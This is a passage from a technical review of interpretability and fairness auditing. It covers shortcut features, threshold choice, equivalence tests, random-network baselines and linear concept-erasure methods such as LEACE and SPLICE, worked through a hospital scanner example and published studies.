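The first check of whether the classifiers used these patterns confirmed that each classifier overpredicted a pattern's associated label on examples that contained the pattern but had a different correct label. A language model then rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second language model checked the result. A pattern counted as used if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, with p below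 0.01. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The table shows four of the patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the associated label with and without the pattern.

| Pattern | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average fall, BERT (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Used | Used |
| Negation in the second sentence | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Used | Used |
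| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | Used | Not used |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | Not used | Not used |

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last pattern as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. Their conclusion is right, but the pattern is a poor example. Its average fall was larger than that of the pattern above it, and it failed the test mainly because there were only 27 edited pairs. With 78 pairs, an effect of the same size and consistency would have passed. The third pattern is better evidence because the same edits clearly affected BERT but had almost no effect on RoBERTa.

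On film reviews, the method found that BERT used none of the 13 patterns it could test, all based on words like "terrible" and "superb". The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so they presumably expressed it in other words. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, but it may still rely on their replacements.

In toxic comment detection, both classifiers used all ten selected patterns. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering the probability of toxicity that BERT assigned by 67 points. Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so this pattern may be legitimate. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effects are upper limits for any one pattern. A human reviewer found that six of 100 accepted edits had changed the correct answer.

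### Choosing latents by correlation or by attribution

An auditor who wants to remove a harmful association has to decide which latents to ablate. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared two ways of choosing them in Gemma-2-9B. Correlation picks latents whose values rise or fall with a demographic group. Attribution picks latents with a large estimated effect on the output,

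log p(y | f) − log p(y | f set to 0)

where y is the start of the model's answer and f is the latent's value. For each method, they removed the top 100 latents per layer.

The model had to assign a race or gender to people's names and to professions. The researchers treated doing this for names as legitimate recognition and for professions as stereotyping. The model also had to assign an education level to each profession. The researchers measured bias by how far its answers about professions were from an even split between groups or, for education, from US statistics. Lower scores mean less bias. The table gives these scores, with accuracy on names in brackets.

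| Task used to choose the latents | Before | Attribution latents removed | Correlation latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names | 0.910 (94.9%) | 0.599 (92.9%) | 1.125 (95.2%) |
| Race of professions | 0.910 (94.9%) | 0.700 (94.3%) | 1.011 (81.1%) |
| Gender of names | 0.686 (87.3%) | 0.644 (88.0%) | 0.656 (87.5%) |
| Gender of professions | 0.686 (87.3%) | 0.662 (87.3%) | 0.690 (87.6%) |
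| Education of professions | 1.692 | 2.969 | 1.172 |

For race, removing attribution latents reduced stereotyping by up to a third with little loss of recognition, while removing correlation latents increased it. The effects for gender were small. For education, the pattern reversed. Without the attribution latents, the model defaulted to "Bachelor" for many professions, and always did so for teachers.

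Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition rely on separate mechanisms, but they report no control with random latents. The leading attribution latents responded to dates, numbers, code and technical language. Shan and Mueller interpret these latents as signs of formality that the model associates with certain groups, but the latents could also help the model write a neatly formatted list. Removing attribution latents made the output about 30% less predictable to another language model, compared with 4% for correlation latents. The benefit for race disappeared when the model had to give the label before the word instead of after it.

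A separate test of gender stereotypes in pronouns also suggests that the choice of latents mattered less than it seems. Removing attribution latents raised accuracy on cases that defy the stereotype from 69.6% to 79.6%, and removing correlation latents raised it to 78.6%. Removing random latents might have helped nearly as much, or not at all.

### Which combinations are a problem

A feature may or may not encode the nuisance factor, here the scanner, and it may or may not affect the model's output, which gives four combinations. A feature encodes the scanner if it depends on the scanner among patients with the same disease status.

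| Encodes the scanner | Drives the diagnosis | Example | What an audit should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | B, in a model that relies on B | Count it as a problem |
| Yes | No | B, in a model that relies only on A | Record it, but not as a fault in the model's behaviour |
| No | Yes | A, in a model that relies on A | Accept it as far as the scanner is concerned |
| No | No | A rib detector with no weight | Ignore it |

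The second combination is worth recording because a new prediction layer trained on the same activations could use B. The auditor should rule out redundancy before assigning a feature to this combination. A feature with the third combination may still be spurious, since it could encode a nuisance factor that nobody has tested.

Mixed features need another test because ablation removes both the legitimate and the spurious part. In a model that relies on C alone, removing C changes 400 diagnoses, but we can't tell from this whether the haze or the scanner's contrast was responsible. Scanning the same patients on the other machine would isolate the scanner's effect. For this model, switching machines would change the diagnosis of all 500 sick patients.

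## How thresholds change what an audit concludes

Most of the tests described so far produce a number, such as a correlation, a retention score or a change in the model's output. To turn that number into a label, an auditor has to choose a threshold.

Suppose the auditor in the invented hospital measures each feature's correlations with disease and with portable scanning. The auditor calls a feature mixed if both correlations reach the cut-off, legitimate if only the disease correlation does, and spurious if only the scanning correlation does. C's correlations are both 0.82, while A and B each have one correlation of 1.00 and one of 0.60.

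| Cut-off | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| 0.7 | Legitimate | Spurious | Mixed |
| 0.9 | Legitimate | Spurious | No label |

For the same network and patients, the share of features labeled mixed is 100%, 33% or 0%, depending on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, feature C gets no label, although it carries information about both disease and scanner. An auditor can therefore find a low share of mixed features simply because the threshold was too high to detect them.

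The cut-off of 0.7 works only because it lies between 0.60, the correlation between disease and scanner in this hospital, and 0.82. If another hospital used portable machines for 450 of its 500 sick patients and 50 of its 500 healthy ones, the correlation between disease and scanner would be 0.80, and a cut-off of 0.7 would label all three features mixed. If scanner type were unrelated to disease in a third hospital, C's correlations would both be 0.58, so C would have no label at 0.7. The features respond to the same things in all three hospitals, but no single cut-off gives one feature of each kind in all of them.

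A better score makes the cut-off matter less. Pohl and colleagues' conditional sensitivity to disease, which holds the scanner fixed, is 1.00 for A, 0 for B and 0.50 for C. The corresponding sensitivity to the scanner, which holds disease fixed, is 0 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.50 for C. With these two scores, A is legitimate and B is spurious at any cut-off above zero, in all three hospitals. Only C's label still depends on the cut-off. C is labelled mixed at cut-offs up to 0.50 and has no label at higher ones.

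### Cut-offs in published audits

Real features rarely have scores as clear as 0 and 1. Fomin classified a latent as a shortcut if its retention fell below 0.5 and also tried two other cut-offs on the 50 latents with the largest weights in the probe.

| Retention cut-off | Latents classified as shortcuts | Share of the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 28% |
| 0.7 | 28 | 56% |

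The share also depends on how many latents the auditor examines. At a cut-off of 0.5, it was 25% for the top 20 latents and 43% for the top 200, probably because lower-ranked latents have smaller weights. A drop of 0.5 is a tenth of a weight of 5 but more than half of a weight of 0.8.

Fomin describes 0.5 as a conservative middle ground, but it is only the middle of the three values in the sweep. A separate check found that latents above 0.5 did better on four other measures of quality, such as firing at more similar rates across datasets. This is good evidence that retention measures something real, but it doesn't support 0.5 in particular, since splitting the latents at 0.3 or 0.7 would probably show the same difference.

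Zero is easier to defend as a cut-off because a latent with negative retention changes sign when one dataset is missing. Evidence that a prompt was malicious becomes evidence that it was harmless, or the reverse. Of the top 200 latents, 21 (about 10%) changed sign, compared with the 43% that fell below 0.5.

A second cut-off affects Fomin's argument that simpler checks miss shortcuts. A check on firing ratios would have passed six of the 14 shortcuts with a cut-off of 1.5, but 11 at 1.0 and only one at 2.0. A stricter check would presumably also flag more of the stable latents, so this doesn't make retention redundant. But the size of retention's advantage depends on the cut-off chosen for the simpler check.

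Changing the cut-offs can change the percentages an audit reports while leaving some of its conclusions intact. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* classifies a latent as "semantic" if the words it most promotes are similar in spelling and meaning, and if its effect is concentrated on a few words. In Gemma-2-9B, the average share of semantic latents per layer was 50.5% with the loosest cut-offs, 25.6% with the ones the researchers chose and 10.0% with the strictest. But the ranking of layers by that share hardly changed. The ranking under the chosen cut-offs had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking under any others in the range. The finding that middle layers have fewer semantic latents is therefore much more secure than any estimate of their number.

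The scores in that study vary smoothly and mostly have a single peak, so there is no natural gap for a cut-off. The researchers instead chose percentile cut-offs that let half the latents in one reference layer pass each of the three tests. This makes the procedure consistent but partly fixes the answer in advance, because half the latents in that layer would pass each test whether the network had many semantic latents or few.

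The researchers then asked a language model to classify latents from the same words, and it agreed with their labels about 91% of the time. But they showed it only latents that had passed all three tests or failed all three. The result therefore gives little evidence about latents that passed one or two, whose labels are most likely to change with the cut-off.

Cut-offs can also determine which features an audit counts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) excludes latents that fire on fewer than 15 samples in two million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), and latents that often stop firing when the researchers shorten the surrounding text. These rules removed 51% of latents from an autoencoder with about 65,000 and 79% from one with about a million. If an auditor then found that 30% of the remaining latents in the larger autoencoder were mixed, the share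 among all its latents could be from 6% to 85%. The researchers acknowledge that their rules may favour simpler features, so mixed latents could be more common among the excluded ones.

### Worst-case scores and the number of datasets

Fomin's retention score has a further complication. It is the smallest of several ratios, one for each dataset left out, and the smallest number in a long list tends to be lower than the smallest in a short one. Suppose chance alone pushes a good latent's ratio below 0.5 in 2% of cases, independently for each dataset. The probability that at least one ratio falls below 0.5 is

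1 − 0.98ⁿ

for n datasets. That is 10% with five datasets, 30% with Fomin's 18 and 64% with 50. An auditor who collected more datasets to be thorough would classify more good latents as shortcuts.

Another effect partly offsets this. Each dataset in a larger collection usually makes up a smaller part of the training data, so leaving one out changes the weights less. The balance depends on the data, but a cut-off of 0.5 is unlikely to be equally strict for two benchmarks of different sizes.

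Replacing the minimum with an average wouldn't help. In the earlier three-hospital example of retention, the ratios for B, the scanner detector, were 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which average to 1.0, the same as A's. For a probe fitted to a single feature by least squares, the average is exactly 1 whenever the datasets are the same size and the feature has the same mean and variance in each. The increases in weight from removing some datasets then cancel the decreases from removing others.

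An auditor could instead measure how low the minimum falls by chance. They would shuffle the malicious prompts among the datasets, then do the same with the harmless ones, so that each artificial dataset keeps its original size and share of malicious prompts. Leaving out the artificial datasets one at a time would give a range of retention scores for latents that can't depend on any particular source. If 5% of these scores fell below 0.4, for instance, a cut-off of 0.4 would have a known false-alarm rate.

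### Statistical significance and the size of a dependence

Another way to avoid choosing a cut-off by hand is to call a feature mixed if it has a statistically significant relationship with both the label and the nuisance factor. At the usual 5% level, a correlation is significant if its size exceeds about

1.96 / √n

where n is the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, that is 0.06. With 100,000 cases, it is 0.006, which corresponds to about 0.004% of the variation in the feature. Audits of medical networks can easily be this large, and Zech and colleagues had even more X-rays.

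A feature might have a true correlation of 0.03 with the scanner among patients with the same disease status. In a sample of 1,000, this correlation would be statistically significant about one time in six, so an auditor would usually conclude that the feature is unrelated to the scanner and call it legitimate. In a sample of 100,000, the correlation would be significant practically every time, and the auditor would call the same feature mixed.

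Correlations of exactly zero are rare. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* describes the "crud factor", the tendency of almost any two psychological measurements to be slightly correlated because many background influences affect both. Even the non-significant correlations in the study's data were larger on average than they would be if every true correlation were zero. Nearly every neuron in a network also responds at least slightly to nuisance factors, so with enough data a significance rule will label nearly every feature as mixed.

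The p-value doesn't help separate serious cases from trivial ones either. Yoo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, simulated an outcome and ten variables that might predict it. Two had a substantial effect, two had a trivial one, two had none but shared an unmeasured cause with the outcome, and four were unrelated to it. With 1,000 cases, only the strongest effects were consistently highly significant. With a million cases, the trivial and confounded variables looked almost as significant as the important ones. Yoo and Ioannidis add that correcting for the number of tests, as auditors do when they control false discoveries, solves only part of the problem. Tiny correlations that really exist aren't false discoveries, so the correction isn't meant to remove them.

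It doesn't follow that auditors can ignore every weak dependence. If 1,000 features each have a correlation of 0.03 with the scanner and are uncorrelated with one another, a linear probe can add up their contributions. The share of variation in scanner type that it explains is

R² = 1,000 × 0.03² = 0.90

so the network would reveal the scanner almost perfectly, even though every feature would look harmless on its own. Real features overlap, which would lower this figure, but a cut-off for single features can still miss information that is spread across many of them. An auditor who uses one should also test the features as a group.

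### Showing that a dependence is negligible

A significance test can't show that a feature is independent of the scanner, because a non-significant result might mean that the dependence is tiny or that the sample is too small to detect it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains how to test directly whether an effect is negligible. The researcher decides on the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out an effect that large or larger.

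For a correlation r, the auditor chooses a bound δ and calculates

Z_L = [z(r) − z(−δ)] √(n − 3)

Z_U = [z(r) − z(δ)] √(n − 3)

where z(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) is a standard transformation that makes the sampling error of a correlation roughly normal. If Z_L is at least 1.645, the data rule out correlations of −δ or below at the 5% level. If Z_U is at most −1.645, they rule out correlations of δ or above. A feature passes only if both conditions hold.

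Suppose the auditor treats a correlation with scanner type of less than 0.10 as negligible. If a feature has a correlation of 0.03 among 1,000 sick patients, Z_L is 4.1 and Z_U is −2.2, so the feature passes. The auditor would then repeat the test among healthy patients, since a feature like C may depend on the scanner in only one group.

An equivalence test combined with an ordinary significance test has four possible outcomes:

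| Sick patients | Observed correlation | Significantly different from 0 | Significantly within ±0.10 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | No | No | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | No | Yes | Negligible |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | Yes | No | Real, and possibly large enough to matter |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes | Real but negligible |

A significance test alone would give the same answer in the first two rows and would count the last row against the feature.

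Equivalence tests need a lot of data. If a feature's true correlation with the scanner is zero, an auditor needs about 850 patients for an 80% chance of showing that the correlation lies within ±0.10, and about 3,400 for ±0.05. With the invented hospital's 500 sick patients, the chance for ±0.10 is only about 45%. The test is also approximate. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* cites simulations in which it missed its intended error rate when both the sample and the bounds were small.

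Choosing δ is harder. Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no theoretical or practical reason to prefer a particular bound should use the smallest effect they have enough data to detect. That would be a poor rule for audits, because a smaller sample would give a wider bound. With 100 patients, the bound would be nearly 0.3, and a feature that clearly responded to the scanner could pass. Hospitals usually do have a practical reason to prefer a particular bound, namely the number of patients who would be misdiagnosed.

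### Setting the cut-off from the costs of mistakes

An auditor who has to keep or delete a feature can make two mistakes. Let a be the cost of losing a legitimate feature, b the cost of keeping a spurious one, and p the probability that the feature is spurious. Deleting the feature has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, because it does harm only if the feature is legitimate. Keeping it has an expected cost of pb. Deleting is therefore better if

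(1 − p)a < pb

which rearranges to

p > a / (a + b)

Suppose the invented hospital plans to share its model with hospitals that assign scanners differently. The network has several other disease detectors, so deleting one legitimate feature would cause only 10 extra wrong diagnoses a year, while keeping a scanner detector would cause 90. The cut-off is then 10/(10 + 90), so the auditor should delete any feature with more than a 10% chance of being spurious.

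Now suppose the model will stay in the first hospital, where the link between scanner and disease is stable, and that the feature may be the only one that detects a rare form of the disease. Deleting the feature would lead to 80 extra wrong diagnoses if it is legitimate, and keeping it would lead to 20 if it is spurious, so the cut-off for deletion rises to 0.80. An auditor should delete a feature with a 40% chance of being spurious in the first case and keep it in the second, and studying the feature's correlations could not give one cut-off that suits both.

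The rule needs a probability, which most audit scores don't provide. A retention of 0.3 doesn't mean that a latent has a 30% or a 70% chance of being a shortcut. To convert a score into a probability, an auditor needs to know how often spurious and legitimate features get that score and how common spurious features are. For example, a test might flag 90% of spurious features and 10% of legitimate ones. In the study by Singla and colleagues, workers judged about 13% of neuron and class pairs to be spurious. In a network with that rate, a flagged feature would have a 57% chance of being spurious. In a network where only 5% of features were spurious, the chance would be 32%. If deleting a legitimate feature is as harmful as keeping a spurious one, the cut-off is 0.5, so the auditor should delete flagged features from the first network and keep them in the second.

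Because features can be redundant, the harm from deleting one also depends on what else the auditor deletes. The rule fits mixed features worst because it assumes that every feature is either legitimate or spurious. The auditor is certain that deleting C loses information about the disease and that keeping it leaves the model dependent on the scanner, so the choice depends on which does more harm.

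### Choices that come before the cut-off

Two auditors could use the same cut-off and still reach different conclusions because they made different choices earlier. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such choices matter when researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's connections that are supposed to account for a particular behaviour. The behaviour studied was GPT-2 Small's ability to complete a sentence with the right name.

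Mahale listed seven kinds of choice, such as what to replace a removed component with and how to measure success, and took every option from published work. After leaving out one option that didn't run, Mahale tried all 15,840 remaining combinations. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour came mainly from early, middle or late layers, and how large the circuit was. If n_c of the N analyses gave statement c, the probability that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is

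F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

This came to 73%. The most common statement was that the behaviour came from early layers (41% of analyses), followed by late layers (28%).

Much of the disagreement was about size. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, 27% of pairs still disagreed. The figure was 38% for random circuits of matching sizes, so the real circuits carry some information about where the behaviour comes from. The 27% is an average across sizes. In a similar breakdown by size, circuits with 5,000 or more connections all led to the same statement, while 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed at each smaller size.

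The boundaries between size classes mattered little, since halving or doubling them all kept the overall disagreement between 72% and 74%. Holding the measure of success constant reduced it to 59%, a larger drop than from holding any other single choice constant. So an audit that varies its final cut-off may be testing one of its less important decisions. Another threshold rejected every possible circuit in 52% of the analyses, and the disagreement figures exclude those analyses. The rejection rate ranged from 0.3% to 78% depending on the measure of success.

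Mahale studied one behaviour in one small model and didn't study feature labels, so 27% isn't an estimate of how often auditors would disagree about whether a feature is spurious. But the same calculation works for labels. In the earlier comparison of seven definitions of a legitimate feature, B got the same verdict every time. A was legitimate under six definitions and spurious under one, so 29% of pairs of definitions disagree. C got a clear verdict under only five definitions, spurious under three and legitimate under two, so 60% of those pairs disagree.

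### Comparing a trained network with a random one

Cut-offs also need a baseline. Auditors often compare a probe's accuracy with guessing, but a probe can beat guessing even on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The mistake there was failing to correct for the number of tests.

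The paper argues that researchers should run the same analysis on a network with random weights, and trust a finding only if the trained network clearly does better. If T is the score of interest and B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with a score of at least T) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough to reach p = 1/21, or 0.048, if none of them scores as high as the trained one.

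In one experiment, researchers trained probes to predict whether film reviews were favourable from the activations of the language model BERT. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing. But they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT, although their advantage grew in later layers. Random layers scramble the words in a review without destroying all the information in them, so a probe can still detect some sentiment. An auditor who used guessing as the baseline would have credited BERT's training with information already available from the text.

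This work is about probes, circuits and similar explanations, and it doesn't test labels such as "legitimate" and "spurious". The random-network baseline seems more useful for legitimate features than for spurious ones. If a random network predicts the disease as well as the trained one does, we have no evidence that training produced a disease detector. But the trained model may still rely on the scanner even if a random network identifies the scanner equally well, because a prediction layer can use the contrast of a portable machine's images whether or not training created the feature that carries it. Treating such a feature as harmless because it does no better than random would be a serious mistake.

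Other baselines are useful for other questions, according to the paper. For example, resetting one block of a network to random weights tests whether that block is responsible for a finding. Like the shuffling test that Spisak uses, this takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the model.

### Reporting a result that depends on a cut-off

The simplest remedy is to report results for a range of cut-offs. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for a filter that selects latents stable enough to be worth interpreting. The researchers fixed the cut-off at 0.5 in advance, then varied it from 0.35 to 0.70. The filter recovered between 29% and 71% of the 17 interpretable latents, and finding each one took between 1.6 and 2.8 evaluations, compared with 8.3 without a filter. The results at 0.5 did not stand out, and a cut-off of 0.60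 needed fewer evaluations but found fewer latents. Reporting the range shows that the filter saves work at every cut-off tested, and that the number of latents it finds depends heavily on the setting.

A curve showing how results change with a threshold usually varies one choice at a time. Repeating the whole analysis at different settings is more informative. *From Packets to Patterns* (2026), which relates latents to students' stress, loneliness and sleep, let 16 latents be active at once, then repeated the analysis with 4, 8, 32 and 64. The results were stable between 8 and 16, but there were fewer robust associations at the higher settings. A curve still doesn't show which features a hospital should delete.

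Fixing the cut-off before looking at the results gives a definite answer and stops researchers from choosing whichever value suits their argument. For example, *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* reports equivalence tests with preregistered bounds of ±0.15. But a preregistered cut-off can still be arbitrary, and it may not transfer to new data. In Fomin's study, the best cut-off for a probe to classify a prompt as malicious ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset.

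For some purposes, an auditor doesn't need a cut-off. To explain why a probe flagged a prompt, Fomin multiplies each latent's contribution by its retention, so a latent with a retention of 0.49 gets almost the same weight as one with 0.51. This changed which latents ranked among the 20 most important for 98% of 1,000 prompts. The latents that dropped out had an average retention of 0.27, and their replacements averaged 0.99, but weighting by retention would produce such a gap even if the new explanations were no better.

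When somebody has to act on each feature, labelling some "undecided" can be more honest than forcing every feature into one of two classes. The cost rule shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose an investigation, such as scanning some patients on both machines, would settle a feature's status, at an expense judged equivalent to five wrong diagnoses. Investigating is then best when keeping the feature and deleting it would each cause more than five wrong diagnoses on average. This covers features with a 6% to 50% chance of being spurious in the model that the hospital plans to share, and 25% to 94% in the model that stays in the first hospital. The feature with a 40% chance of being spurious falls into both ranges, so both auditors should investigate before they decide.

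Mahale proposes a different test, which allows a claim into official documentation only if a large enough share of reasonable analyses support it. If that share were 80%, the definitions in the hospital example would make A legitimate (six of seven) and B spurious (seven of seven). C would remain undecided because only three of the five clear verdicts agree. A claim that passes this test can still be wrong, because the analyses may all overlook the same nuisance factor.

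Unless someone removes an undecided feature, it stays in the model and continues to affect predictions, so in practice the auditor has treated it as legitimate. If C is the only feature the model uses and the auditor leaves it undecided, the hospital keeps missing the 100 sick patients on fixed machines while it waits for more evidence.

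## Removing the nuisance part of a mixed representation

Many researchers have tried to transform the activations to remove only the nuisance information, so that they don't have to choose between deleting and keeping a mixed feature like C. Their usual goal is linear erasure, meaning that no linear classifier can recover Z from the transformed activations. This is difficult when Y and Z are correlated, because any feature that predicts who is sick also partly predicts who was on a portable machine.

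To simplify the arithmetic, we code Y as +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, and Z as +1 for portable machines and −1 for fixed ones. Both then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so their covariance equals their correlation, 0.6. Suppose at first that the network stores only A, which equals Y, and B, which equals Z.

### Projecting out what a probe finds

Iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear probe to predict Z and removes the direction that the probe used. If the probe's weights are w, each activation vector x becomes

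x − w (w · x) / (w · w)

The researcher then trains a new probe on the result and repeats the procedure until a probe does no better than guessing.

In the hospital example, the first probe uses B, and the projection removes B. The second probe can use only A, but A still predicts the scanner correctly for 800 of the 1,000 patients, so the procedure removes A as well and leaves no feature for diagnosing patients.

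Stopping after one round would have preserved A here, but Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that even the first round can damage task features. They studied probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest examples. Such a probe can put weight on task features even if the nuisance features alone would give perfect accuracy. This happens when the task features also predict the correct nuisance label for the examples nearest the boundary.

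For example, suppose B still has the right sign for every patient, but its size is 1 for the 800 patients who fit the usual pattern and 3 for the 200 exceptions. A probe that uses B alone has a margin of 1. A probe that weights A and B equally puts every patient 1.41 from the boundary, so training selects it. Projecting out that direction leaves only A − B, which is zero for sick patients on portable machines and healthy patients on fixed ones. After one round, these 400 sick and 400 healthy patients are indistinguishable.

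Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in experiments on one synthetic and three text datasets. The stronger the correlation between label and nuisance factor, the more task information the projections removed, until the classifier did no better than chance. When they applied the method to classifiers that hadn't used the nuisance factor, the classifiers either started using it or became less accurate. A fall in accuracy after projection is therefore poor evidence that a model relied on the property targeted for removal. The loss of task information may also help explain why Fomin's probe for malicious prompts got worse on average without the directions that identified datasets.

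### Least-squares erasure

A probe isn't necessary for linear erasure. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of Z does better than a constant guess, under any convex measure of error.
- The average activation vector is the same for every value of Z.
- Every activation has zero covariance with Z.

The second condition implies the first because, with a convex measure of error, replacing each image's activations with its group's average can't increase a linear predictor's error. If the groups have the same average, this replacement makes all the activations identical, so the predictor can't use them to tell the groups apart.

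A linear transformation P therefore erases Z exactly when P Σ_xz = 0, where Σ_xz is the covariance between the activations and Z. Many transformations meet this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − E[x])

The matrix W whitens the activations, which means that it rescales them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Q keeps only the part that lies along the whitened covariance with Z, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula then subtracts the result from x. When Z is a single yes-or-no property, this amounts to

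r(x) = x − Cov(x, Z) (Ẑ − E[Ẑ]) / Var(Ẑ)

where Ẑ is the best linear prediction of Z from the activations. B makes that prediction perfect in the hospital, so Ẑ = Z. The covariances with Z are 0.6 for A and 1 for B, so A becomes Y − 0.6Z and B becomes 0.

| Patients | Number | A before | A after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, portable | 400 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Disease, fixed | 100 | 1 | 1.6 |
| No disease, portable | 100 | −1 | −1.6 |
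| No disease, fixed | 400 | −1 | −0.4 |

The new feature averages zero on both types of machine, as it should. Its variance and its covariance with Y are both 0.64, so its correlation with the disease is 0.64 / 0.8, or 0.8. In general, if Y and Z have a correlation of ρ, a perfect disease detector has, after this removal, a correlation of √(1 − ρ²) with the disease. That is 0.95 when ρ is 0.3 but only 0.44 when ρ is 0.9.

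A cut-off at zero would still diagnose everyone correctly because this example has no noise. But the gap between the two largest groups has shrunk from 2 to 0.8, so in a real network, where features are noisy, these patients would become the hardest to diagnose.

### Preserving the covariance with the label

LEACE doesn't use the label, so it can't favour information about the disease. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added the label to the problem. Their method, SPLICE, looks for the transformation that changes the activations least while meeting two constraints:

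P Σ_xz = 0 and P Σ_xy = Σ_xy

They call the first the kernel constraint, because the kernel of P is the set of directions that P sends to zero. It guarantees linear erasure. The second is the range constraint, because it requires the output of P to include the directions that covary with Y. The solution is

P = W⁺ V (Uᵀ V)⁻¹ Uᵀ W

where W again whitens the activations. The columns of U span the whitened directions that are uncorrelated with Z. Those of V span the whitened covariance with Y, together with the directions unrelated to either Y or Z. A solution exists only if the covariances with Y and Z don't share a direction.

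The table compares SPLICE with LEACE and an older method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), which uses an orthogonal projection to remove the covariance with Z.

| Method | A becomes | B becomes | Covariance of A with disease | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | 0.74 (Y − 0.6Z) | −0.44 (Y − 0.6Z) | 0.47 | 1.53 |
| LEACE | Y − 0.6Z | 0 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| SPLICE | 1.56 (Y − 0.6Z) | 0.94 (Y − 0.6Z) | 1.00 | 2.13 |

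SPLICE restores A's covariance with the disease to 1, but only by scaling up the signal that LEACE leaves. The correlation is 0.8 for all three methods because multiplying a feature by a constant doesn't change its correlations.

This is an instance of a theorem in the same paper. If two projections have the same kernel, meaning they send the same directions to zero, then linear classifiers retrained on their outputs without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) make identical predictions, assuming the training loss has a single best solution. The proof shows that an invertible linear map connects the two sets of projected activations, so retraining can undo the difference by adjusting the classifier's weights. The information a projection loses therefore depends only on its kernel, which is the same for SAL, LEACE and SPLICE.

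The choice between LEACE and SPLICE can still matter if the prediction layer stays frozen. Suppose the layer diagnoses disease whenever A exceeds 0.5. For the 400 sick patients on portable machines, A is 0.4 after LEACE, so the model misses them, but 0.63 after SPLICE, so it diagnoses them.

The choice of erasure method can also matter if retraining includes regularisation, as it did when Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tested the methods on *Bias in Bios*, a collection of short biographies. They trained BERT to recognise professors and then erased gender from its last layer. In the most lopsided version of the training data, 90% of the biographies described male professors or women in other jobs. SPLICE kept all of the covariance between the activations and the profession, while LEACE kept 7% of it and SAL 0.1%, measured by squared length.

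On test biographies where gender and profession were unrelated, SPLICE gave better overall and worst-group accuracy than the other two methods when the training correlation was strong. The theorem suggests why. A signal reduced to 7% of its squared length keeps about a quarter of its length, so the classifier needs weights about four times as large to use it fully, and the penalty on large weights discourages this. With a very weak penalty, the methods' results were indistinguishable. SPLICE's advantage here seems to come from keeping the task signal large enough for a regularised classifier to use, not from retaining more information.

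The choice of method mattered much less with all 28 professions and their natural, weaker correlation with gender. The "TPR gap" is the difference between how often a classifier correctly recognises men's professions and how often it correctly recognises women's.

| Method | Accuracy, frozen layer | TPR gap, frozen layer | Accuracy, retrained | TPR gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
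| SAL | 78.4% | 13.3 | 81.5% | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
| SPLICE | 81.1% | 12.4 | 81.6% | 13.3 |

Even though each method removed gender from the last layer in the linear sense, most of the gap remained.

Keeping the covariance also doesn't guarantee that a frozen model behaves as before. In one experiment, language models completed sentences such as "the plumber wanted that", and the researchers measured how the odds of "he" over "she" depended on two scores for each profession, one for gender stereotypes (as with "plumber") and one for factual gender (as with "waitress"). In Llama 2 7B, a one-point rise in the stereotype score originally multiplied the odds by 3.6, and SPLICE reduced this factor to 0.8. But SPLICE also strengthened the factual association, raising its factor from 15.7 to 24.3, much as it stretches the disease signal in the hospital example. LEACE lowered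 the factual factor to 12.1.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance helps. They also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

### Estimating both kinds of direction together

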